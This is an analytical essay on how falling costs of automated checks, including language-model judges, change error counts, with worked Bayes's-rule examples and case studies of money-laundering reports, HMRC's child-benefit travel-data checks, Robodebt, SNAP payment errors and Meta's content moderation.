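Jev's design makes it easy to add criteria. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, extra questions barely change the response time, and the company advises developers to split a broad question into specific ones. Instead of asking for a rating of a startup's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation. Extra questions also cost little. If TypeSafe bills a 30-token question like any other input, a million additional questions cost about $1.26. But each question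 can produce a wrong flag. With a false-positive rate of 1% per criterion and independent errors, an acceptable report has a 3% chance of at least one wrong flag under three criteria and 18% under twenty.

Checks on intermediate steps are spreading to the work of AI systems. Under the heading "Verify everything", Almeida suggests using Jev to check people's prompts to language models, the models' reasoning and their final output, so each answer has at least three things to check. Companies could also check more often, for example by reviewing their suppliers every day, or whenever a record changes, instead of once a year.

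Other checks don't replace human work. To improve search results, Willison has fetched 100 likely matches with a cheaper method and used Jev to score each one for relevance. Nobody would pay a person to make 100 judgments for every search. Willison also had Jev rate whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", and Cupertino ranked first and East Palo Alto last. Jev's scores come without explanations, so a user can't tell what produced that ranking. The experiment does little harm, but Willison hopes that nobody will rank job applicants this way.

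Finally, a lower price lets organisations use some checks to check others, which need not add errors. If a second model has to confirm every flag, false positives fall, but how much depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine language models from seven families judged the same items, on three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. That figure applies to those models and tasks, but an organisation that treats nine agreeing verdicts as nine separate pieces of evidence will overestimate the value of the extra checks.

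Low prices also make it easier to measure mistakes. Willison notes that thousands of experimental prompts to Jev cost a few cents. A developer can therefore test it on many cases before using it, but still has to find cases whose correct answers are known.

### Hill's hypothesis and when it would fail

Hill's "Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation" is that organisations will use more evaluation in total, including evaluation that was previously too expensive to justify, if the cost and delay of each evaluation fall far enough, there is substantial unmet demand, and other costs do not dominate. Hill presents this as a hypothesis to test and offers no data on how many evaluations organisations make. The paper treats TypeSafe's performance figures as a vendor's claims.

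Hill expects little or no growth in the number of checks when an organisation has few unmet needs or when further checks would add little value. For example, a consultancy whose clients care about only three of twenty criteria gains nothing from checking the other seventeen. The same applies where laws or professional rules restrict automation, or where managers do not trust the model enough to use it. Growth could also be confined to routine checks, while difficult or high-stakes ones remain scarce.

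Costs other than the model call may matter most. Suppose the bank uses Jev at Karo's price, and a clerk earning $20 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each flag, which costs $1. Since the model flags about 1% of payments, review adds about 1 cent to the average cost of a check, roughly 80 times the price of the model call. A check on a regular bill avoids a loss of only 0.9 cents, so the bank would leave regular bills unchecked. If it blocked flagged payments without review, checking regular bills would be profitable again. Leaving the mistakes to customers thus gives an organisation a reason to check everything, including payments that would not be worth checking if it reviewed its flags properly.

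### Estimates of demand

There seems to be no published estimate of how strongly demand for automated checks responds to price. Karo reports that nearly 13% of the paying teams on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service through which developers call models from many companies, used Jev within 24 hours of its release. This was the fastest adoption of any model on the service, but it reflects curiosity about a new product more than demand. The figure doesn't show how many checks those teams made before or whether they kept using Jev.

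The available estimates are for tokens, and none separates checks from other uses. Demirer and colleagues, whose estimate was just above 1, also found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Many buyers evidently moved to better models instead of paying less per token. Buyers of checks could do the same, which would raise accuracy more than volume. But customers chose much weaker models for translation than for programming, and they may also choose weaker models for simple, routine checks.

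According to *State of AI*, businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists and automated development pipelines are very sensitive to cost. Many automated checks run in such pipelines, so demand for checks may be more elastic than demand for language models overall, though the study doesn't measure this.

Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether lower prices raise or reduce the number of tokens per request, because their elasticity estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method. Among coding agents, tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. Some of this growth may be checking, since *The Headless Firm* describes models that use extra computation to verify their own reasoning, but longer tasks would produce the same increase.

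Energy use is a better-measured comparison. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites one review that put the typical rebound at 20 to 40% of the saving, before effects on the wider economy, and another that found rebounds larger than the saving may be rare. For small improvements, a rebound of 20 to 40% corresponds roughly to an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4. If the price of a check falls a hundredfold and the false-positive rate falls to a fifth, false positives rise only if the elasticity is above 0.35, so they would fall over most of that range. If the false-positive rate only halved, the threshold would be 0.15, and false positives would rise over the whole range. Energy is only a loose guide, though, because people need only so much heating, while an organisation can keep inventing new criteria.

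### Growth that has other causes

The number of checks can also grow even if their price stays the same. If the bank had to pay a $5,000 fine for every fraud it missed, in addition to the $500 loss, a check on an unusual payment to a familiar account would avoid an average loss of 99 cents instead of 9. The bank would then make those 300,000 checks even at 50 cents each. Fear of a possible fine has the same effect, as when banks report customers to protect themselves from liability. A legal duty to check every item applies whether or not a check saves more than it costs.

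The number of checks can also rise because there are more items to check. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited by Hill, argue that generative AI lets organisations produce plausible documents faster than they can evaluate them. If a company's staff write twice as many reports and the company still checks a tenth of them, the number of checks doubles even if the price stays the same.

Mixing up these causes can badly distort an estimate of elasticity. Suppose the price of a check falls a hundredfold and an organisation makes 20 times as many checks. If the whole increase were a response to price, the elasticity would be 0.65. If the number of items doubled, a new law raised coverage from a tenth to a half, and only the remaining doubling, from extra criteria, was a response to price, the elasticity would be 0.15. If the false-positive rate also fell to a fifth, the organisation would have four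 times as many false positives as before. With only the doubling caused by price, it would have had 60% fewer.

Researchers can remove the effect of additional items by counting checks per item, and the effect of legal requirements by comparing organisations that pay the same price under different laws. But the causes are not fully independent. Chang argues that clients and courts come to expect the thoroughness that cheaper tools allow, and that lower compliance costs may encourage governments to regulate more. That argument is about legal work and is partly speculative, but a legislature is more likely to require a check on every payment when the check costs a fraction of a cent than when it costs $5. Cheap language models may also lead to both more items and more checks, since they can write reports as well as judge them.

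## Searching where the target is rarer: fraud and benefit checks

An organisation that can afford only a few checks usually spends them on the cases that look most suspicious. As checks get cheaper, it moves on to cases where fraud is rarer, and a flag from the same detector is less likely to be right. Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much less likely.

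### Bayes's rule

Applied to a check, the rule is

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the check catches, or one minus the miss rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all checked items that are harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are acceptable but flagged.

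Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the rule to software that detects computer break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher chance because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, which is the fallacy in the title.

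Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software recognises all 20 records, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of its alarms false. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 67% to 58%. The false-positive rate matters far more, because it applies to almost every record. If the software groups the records into 100,000 events and wrongly flags one event in a thousand, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2%.

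Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions would probably not increase as quickly, so the base rate would fall. Recent evidence fits this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. Other operations may do much better, but this rate is well below even Axelsson's 2%.

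### The next 990,000 cases

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claims and ranks them by how suspicious they look. Of the 10,000 most suspicious, 10% are fraudulent. Of the other 990,000, 0.1% are. The agency's check detects 90% of frauds and has a false-positive rate of 1% in both groups:

| | 10,000 most suspicious | Other 990,000 | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
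| Frauds caught | 900 | 891 | 1,791 |
| False positives | 90 | 9,890 | 9,980 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% | 15% |

The odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent are the odds of fraud before the check, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This check detects 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90 in either group. Among the most suspicious claims, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 1 after a flag. Among the rest, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 11.

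To make flags in the larger group as reliable as those in the smaller one, the agency would need to cut the false-positive rate roughly 110-fold, to about 0.009%. A check with a tenth of the old false-positive rate, run on all the claims, would still wrongly flag about 1,000 people. The old check wrongly flagged 90 when the agency ran it on only the most suspicious claims.

The wider search still nearly doubles the number of frauds caught, but it adds 11 false positives for each additional fraud. An agency that looked only at its overall precision would underestimate that ratio. A precision of 15% means fewer than six false positives per fraud, but that average includes the 900 easy catches the agency was already making.

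Real detectors rarely have the same error rates in both groups. A detector is probably most likely to flag an honest claim when it looks suspicious, so its false-positive rate may well be lower among ordinary claims. But if the agency's ranking uses the same warning signs as the detector, most frauds in the larger group lack those signs, and the detector will catch fewer than 90% of them.

### Card payments and reports of suspicion

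Card issuers routinely screen payments this way. The legitimate payments they decline are hard to count because a customer who pays with another card gives the issuer no sign that its decision was wrong. Estimates of these declines come largely from companies that sell fraud detection and define a wrongful decline in different ways, so the estimates are a poor basis for judging whether total errors have gone up.

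Public bodies publish more about suspected money laundering. Banks screen transactions, mostly with software, and must report suspicious ones to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes some of them to investigators. In the United States, that unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to FinCEN's *First Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System* (1998), the system processed about 150,000 reports in its first two years. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 4.8 million for that year alone, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Part of the growth since 1998 comes from new kinds of filer, since the early figure covers only banks and other deposit-takers. The recent figures also leave out follow-up and amended reports, which Thomson Reuters estimates would add about 20%.

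Reports of suspicion rose by 41% in Germany in 2025, to 374,693 reports covering 3.2 million transactions (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*). But in the United Kingdom they fell by 0.6%, to 866,616, in the year to March 2025 (Insolvency Practitioners Association, 2026, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*). British banks presumably had access to much the same software as German ones, so cheaper screening can't be the whole explanation for either figure.

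It is harder to find out how many reports lead to further action. Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions, and the intelligence unit decides which of them are suspicious. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) records just over 3 million such reports received during the year and 92,043 transactions declared suspicious, or about 3%. Only about 40% of the reports rested on an actual suspicion. The institutions had to file the rest because the transactions met fixed criteria, so the 3% figure doesn't mean they were wrong 97% of the time.

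Most American figures give the share of investigations that involved reports, not the share of reports that led to investigations. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax service's criminal division in 2025 began with a filing from a financial institution, usually a suspicious-activity report. In 88.6% of the cases opened, the main subject had at least one filing. Reading either percentage as the share of reports that lead to an investigation would be a version of the base-rate fallacy, because nearly every report could concern an honest customer even if nearly every criminal had a report on file.

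A rough estimate from FinCEN's data is that at most about 20,000 reports filed in 2025, or 0.4% of the national total, involved the subjects of investigations in five of the FBI's case programmes. The share of useful reports must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may help with a case years later. A system can evidently be useful even when most of its flags lead nowhere, as the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that such reports assisted in £230.4 million of asset denials in the year ending 2023, 36% of the total value.

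These totals do not show whether the banks' checks became more accurate, because they include only filed reports, not the transactions that software screened or the alerts that staff dismissed before filing. The law also requires banks to report suspicion rather than guilt, so a bank may have been required to report an honest customer.

### Crying wolf

A bank may be fined for failing to report a money launderer, while a needless report costs it little. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takats, 2007) models the effect of these incentives when banks monitor transactions and the government uses their reports to choose whom to investigate. In the model, if the fines are excessive, banks report transactions that are less suspicious, and the government learns less from each report.

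In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 customers who each have a 20% chance of being a launderer and 99,000 who each have a 0.1% chance. Preparing a report costs $100. If the fine is $10,000 for each unreported launderer, the bank reports only the first group, because failing to report a customer in the second group carries an average fine of $10. If the fine is $1 million, that average rises to $1,000, and the bank reports all 100,000 customers.

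Now suppose the police can investigate only 500 reports and have no way to tell them apart. With the lower fine, they investigate 500 of 1,000 reports and find about 100 launderers. With the higher fine, they investigate 500 of 100,000 and find one or two, so almost all the launderers escape even though the bank has reported every one. Wider coverage by a detector can increase misses as well as false positives if a flag prevents harm only after someone has investigated it.

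This holds only if the police cannot sort the reports. If the bank gave its own honest estimate of each customer's risk, the police would start with the first group and lose nothing. Intelligence units also sort reports themselves. The German unit sent far fewer analyses to law enforcement in 2025 even though it received many more reports. Boffa links the drop to a sharper focus on risk, so the unit may have become better at discarding weak reports, and the drop may not be a sign of dilution.

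Takats found the empirical evidence consistent with the model. A later Italian study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), is more encouraging about pressure on banks. It compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterward, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two results are compatible. Unlike a larger fine, which only makes a bank more afraid of missing something, an inspection can show the bank what it has missed. The number of good reports can also rise while their share of the total falls.

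By the same calculation, if an AI agent could prepare the bank's report for $5 instead of $100, the bank would report everybody once the fine exceeded $5,000. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance tools, expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically.

### Child benefit and the missing employment check

About 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom receive child benefit from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Claimants generally have to live in the country, but HMRC relies on them to report a move abroad. If they don't, payments can continue for years. In 2024 HMRC started looking for unreported moves in travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, examined the results in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

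HMRC began with a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office matched their names to airline data and returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data were unreliable on their own because they record intended journeys, including cancelled ones. Experienced staff therefore looked up each person in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and removed 527 who still seemed to have a job in the UK. After some smaller exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country.

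HMRC judged 61% of the suspended claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. The new check was more precise than the old ones, but it still stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants. They made up only 0.7% of the sample, but the ineligible claimants HMRC found made up only 1.1%. So even with a low false-positive rate, HMRC wrongly suspended about six claimants for every ten it suspended correctly. HMRC planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's ratio, it would also have suspended payments to about 47,000 eligible claimants.

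The first full rollout, from August to October 2025, went much worse. HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped. It had meant to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A ministerial answer to the UK Parliament (2025) gave the reason for the move as a wish "to streamline the process". HMRC had expanded the matching of names against travel records, which costs little per name, while postponing the PAYE check, which needs a trained person's judgment.

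The search also widened by accident. The Home Office looked for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some of the claims HMRC questioned were for children born after the supposed absence.

In September 2026 Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, sent Parliament's Treasury Committee updated figures, which can be set beside those of the pilot:

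| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 | about 9,300 |
| Eligible | 1,411 | about 14,400 |
| Precision | 61% | 39% |

About 100 cases were still open. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports an earlier, higher count of 17,048, but that figure covers payments HMRC had resumed by the end of December, not claimants it had confirmed as eligible.

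Accuracy fell, so this is not a case of a better check making more mistakes. But the drop explains less than half of the increase in mistakes. HMRC suspended payments to 6.5 times as many people as in the pilot. If precision had stayed at 61%, about 9,200 of them would have been eligible, compared with 1,411 in the pilot. The drop in precision added roughly another 5,200.

The missing PAYE check accounts for much of that drop. When HMRC ran a simplified version of the check in October and November, it restored 5,327 payments, more than a third of those it had wrongly stopped. In The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, one claimant, a Tesco employee, complained that his PAYE records would have shown he lived in the UK. Residents of Northern Ireland fared worst. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of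 Ireland, across a land border where nobody records travellers. Of the 826 people HMRC questioned there, 744 were eligible, so precision was 10%.

The count of errors is uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 14,400 may therefore not have been eligible.

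HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. The families therefore bore most of the burden of the wrong flags, including weeks without the money and, for many, a form with more than 70 questions.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the beginning, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to the Republic. It also gave claimants a month to reply before it suspended anything, which makes each false positive much less harmful. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and in almost half of the closed ones the claimant was ineligible. The final share may be higher, because in the first rollout eligible claimants' cases closed sooner, and the ineligible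 share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering widening the search again, this time deliberately, by looking for absences over a longer period. It would add safeguards against the mistakes of 2025.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a cheaper method that was also less accurate. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported for each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match and the recipient supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

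Someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has an annual income of $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they hid $1,000 every fortnight. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

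Before Robodebt, staff would often ask employers for payslips. Robodebt left it to recipients to find them, sometimes years later, which saved the government most of the work. Reviews grew from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When approving a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so 433,000 is not an exact count of false positives.

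Robodebt, often the first example people think of when they worry about automated checks, is of little use for understanding accurate ones. Its error rate and its volume both rose, so the increase in errors can be predicted without Bayes's rule. It does show how an agency can cut the cost of a check by making the person being checked find the evidence. HMRC did something similar when it asked claimants for bank statements and doctors' letters before looking at its own employment records.

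### Checks that could reduce errors

Cheap checks can also reduce errors in benefit payments. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies calculate each household's benefit, and they sometimes pay too much or too little. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of its benefits will have to fund part of those benefits itself, which could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. States therefore want to find mistakes before they pay.

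*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal data on errors in past cases to simulate three ways of finding mistakes. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest for mistakes. In the second, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, for staff to examine. The third combines the two by having staff examine the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags.

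The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are correct. It did not use a real language model. Staff are assumed to spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors among them. Without a flag, they spend ten minutes searching one part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of fixing any errors there.

Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia, or some similar mix) that started at or above 6%, the numbers brought below that level were:

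| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk ranking alone | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Both combined | 26 |

AI flags alone do worst because some errors leave no trace in the documents, such as a second job the applicant never mentions. In Massachusetts, AI flags alone never reach the target, while in California they reach it with about a tenth of the staff time that risk ranking needs. Where the combined method and risk ranking both reach the target, risk ranking typically costs about seven times as much.

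Total errors fall here for reasons that don't apply to the travel data. Mistakes are common in SNAP, so the base rate is fairly high. Staff look at each flag before anything happens to the household, and the simulation assumes that they dismiss every false one. A false positive therefore takes five minutes of staff time and never changes a payment.

The simulation's weakest assumption is its 80% precision. Chohlas-Wood varied most of the other assumptions and found that the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions, but did not vary this one separately. The simulation also applies the same precision to every part of a case, however rare errors are in that part. By Bayes's rule, 80% precision requires a false-positive rate of about 1% if 5% of earned-income records contain a visible error, but about 0.1% if only 0.5% of medical-expense records do.

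Lower precision would probably not erase the savings. At 40% precision, staff would examine twice as many flags for each real error, which would cost about as much as spending ten minutes on each flag instead of five. Chohlas-Wood tested ten minutes per flag, and risk ranking still cost about four times as much as the combined method. False flags could also leave errors undetected, because staff who have examined a case's flags don't search the rest of it. A household with one false flag and one unflagged error would not get the ordinary search that might have found the error.

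The simulation doesn't measure how the checks would affect applicants. If staff can't resolve a flag from the file, they may ask the household for more documents, delaying its food assistance even if it eventually receives the right amount. Chohlas-Wood recommends that trials first compare AI flags with independent human assessments of the same cases, and that they record processing times and paperwork along with payment errors.

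## One system deciding for billions of posts: content moderation

In the SNAP simulation, staff dismiss every false flag before it affects a household. On social networks, software usually removes a post first, and a person reviews the decision later, if at all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched off some of its automated checks in 2025 and began to replace human reviewers with language models in 2026. It has published estimates of its own mistakes through both of these large changes.

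### From post to penalty

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes several kinds of automated check. Rate limits cap how quickly an account can post or take other actions, mainly to stop bots. Matching software looks for copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes identical or nearly identical copies. AI models can also recognise violations that are new to Meta. They may leave a post alone, remove it, or "demote" it so that fewer people see it. They also select posts for human reviewers, who get the most severe and fastest-spreading cases first, along with posts that users have reported.

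When Meta removes content, it can add a strike to the user's account. Strikes lead to restrictions, and Meta can disable an account that has enough of them, or sooner if a violation is severe enough. Users can appeal removals and bans.

In the European Union, software made about four in five of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2025, but its share varied widely:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated share |
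|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

People still made most of the decisions that depend heavily on context, such as whether a remark between friends is bullying or a joke. Facebook also demoted almost 9 million EU posts as misinformation in those six months, 78% of them automatically. Users are less likely to notice a wrong demotion than a wrong removal, and Meta's published counts of false positives cover only removals.

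Posts go up without prior approval, so most moderation works as a detector. Moderation of advertising is closer to a gate, because Meta reviews each advertisement, mainly with software, when the advertiser orders it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, about 13 million, were removed after someone reported them, so they had evidently passed this review and reached users.

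### The same mistake in a million posts

Suppose a slang expression that sounds like a threat appears in 1,000,000 harmless posts. If 1,000 reviewers each judge 1,000 of the posts, and 2% of the reviewers mistake the expression for a threat, they remove about 20,000 posts. If a single model judges all the posts and has a 2% chance of misclassifying the expression, the expected number of removals is also 20,000, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000,000.

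Relying on one system therefore doesn't raise the average number of mistakes. Over thousands of expressions, the model's error rate would be much like the reviewers', but the mistakes would fall on different people. Anyone who uses one of these expressions runs a 2% risk each time with human reviewers, whereas the model removes every post containing an expression it misreads and leaves most people at no risk.

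Appeals also work less well. If all 20,000 users appeal and a randomly chosen second reviewer looks at each post, about 19,600 get their posts back, but none do if the same model decides the appeals in the same way.

A shared fault is easier to repair, though. Once engineers find it, they can correct the model and restore all 1,000,000 posts, whereas a manager would have to track down the 20 reviewers who misunderstood the expression. Human reviewers are also less independent than the example assumes, because they follow the same written rules. If the rules wrongly list the expression as a threat, all thousand reviewers will remove posts that use it.

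Matching software can repeat one reviewer's mistake across many posts. If a reviewer wrongly marks a news photograph as terrorist propaganda, the software may remove every copy that other people post.

Simple rules about behaviour can cause similar errors. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, during a national day of action. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the group could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta apologised and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered an automated system. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then said instead that its security systems had detected a tool based on the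 language model Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

Whichever explanation is right, the trigger was an unusual burst of activity. A rule that treats bursts as suspicious is most likely to suspend a campaign on its busiest day, when that does the most damage. It would do the same to other campaigns, whatever their politics.

### Meta's estimates of its mistakes

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks (Meta, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). At that rate, every million removals would include 100,000 to 200,000 acceptable posts.

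In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It switched off automated systems that were wrong too often, required stronger evidence before others could remove a post, and sometimes added several layers of review. For less severe violations it relied more on reports from users. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

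Part of the 75% fall in mistakes came from removing less. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, removals fell by as much as 50%. Halving removals at the same precision would halve mistakes. If removals did fall by half, a 75% fall in mistakes means the share of removals that were wrong also halved, for example from 15% to 7.5%. Meta did not publish enough to separate the two effects. Social Media Today also pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes, and noted a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying.

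Less checking should also mean more misses. Meta measures these by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. In early 2025 the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It rose again in the second quarter, and Meta gave that work as the reason. In most other categories prevalence barely moved. The checks Meta dropped there had apparently prevented few views of violating posts, much as the bank's last 600,000 checks caught only 11 frauds.

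Meta's first worldwide estimates, for the third quarter of 2025, put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's written summary of the quarter contains only the percentages, but the counts are consistent with them. At 90% precision, 36.5 million wrong removals imply about 365 million total removals, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) mentions hundreds of millions of actions against spam on Facebook each quarter.

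Together, the two counts come to about 570,000 wrong removals a day. Meta instead emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted. Both figures are accurate because people posted hundreds of billions of items. If they posted at least 200 billion, the share was below 0.03%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide since January. If 52.7 million is less than a tenth of the old quarterly total, Meta was previously making more than 5.7 million mistakes a day. If one or two in ten removals were wrong, it was removing at least 29 million posts a day, far more than "millions" would normally mean. The most likely explanation is that some of the figures include spam and others don't.

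Meta's rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long that was, but if it lasted a week, at the previous quarter's pace, the bug would have added at least 4 million wrong removals while raising the quarterly total by only about 8%. A three-month average can hide a fault that was serious while it lasted. Bugs can also cause misses, as in early 2025, when one reduced the amount of organised-hate content that Facebook acted on.

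Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the newest figures, with precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Its summary does not give the number of false positives.

| Period | Precision on Facebook | Precision on Instagram | Violent content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% for Meta as a whole, without spam attacks | as for Facebook | 0.06–0.07% |
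| Third quarter of 2025 | over 90% | over 87% | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | little changed | little changed | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% | 0.20–0.21% |

The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, but not all of the increase can be attributed to lighter checking. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label its samples, which raised the measured figure. Meta attributes the rise in 2026 to world events.

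### How far removals could grow

On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from about 13% to about 8%, so total removals could have grown by a factor of 13/8, or about 63%, before the number of wrong removals exceeded its earlier level. Starting from the 125 million removals that Instagram's count implies for the third quarter of 2025, that limit is about 203 million removals. At that point, Instagram would wrongly remove as many posts as before but correctly remove 72% more. On Facebook, the share of wrong removals fell only from about 10% to 9%, so total removals could have grown by 11%.

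Precision rises with the base rate, so it can go up even when the check hasn't improved, for example when war or unrest fills people's feeds with violent videos.

Overall precision also depends mainly on the most common kind of removal. If Facebook removed 300 million posts as spam with 95% precision and 8 million as threats with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 94%. But two in five of the posts removed as threats would be harmless, and falsely accusing someone of making a threat is probably worse than falsely accusing them of sending spam.

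### Language models take over the reviews

In March 2026 Meta said it would rely less on outside firms such as Accenture to review posts and more on systems built on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

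Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. These figures are averages from internal tests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which also summarises the Financial Times report. The newspaper's informants said the change would save billions of dollars and was mainly intended to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, which Meta denies. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta also rejects this criticism.

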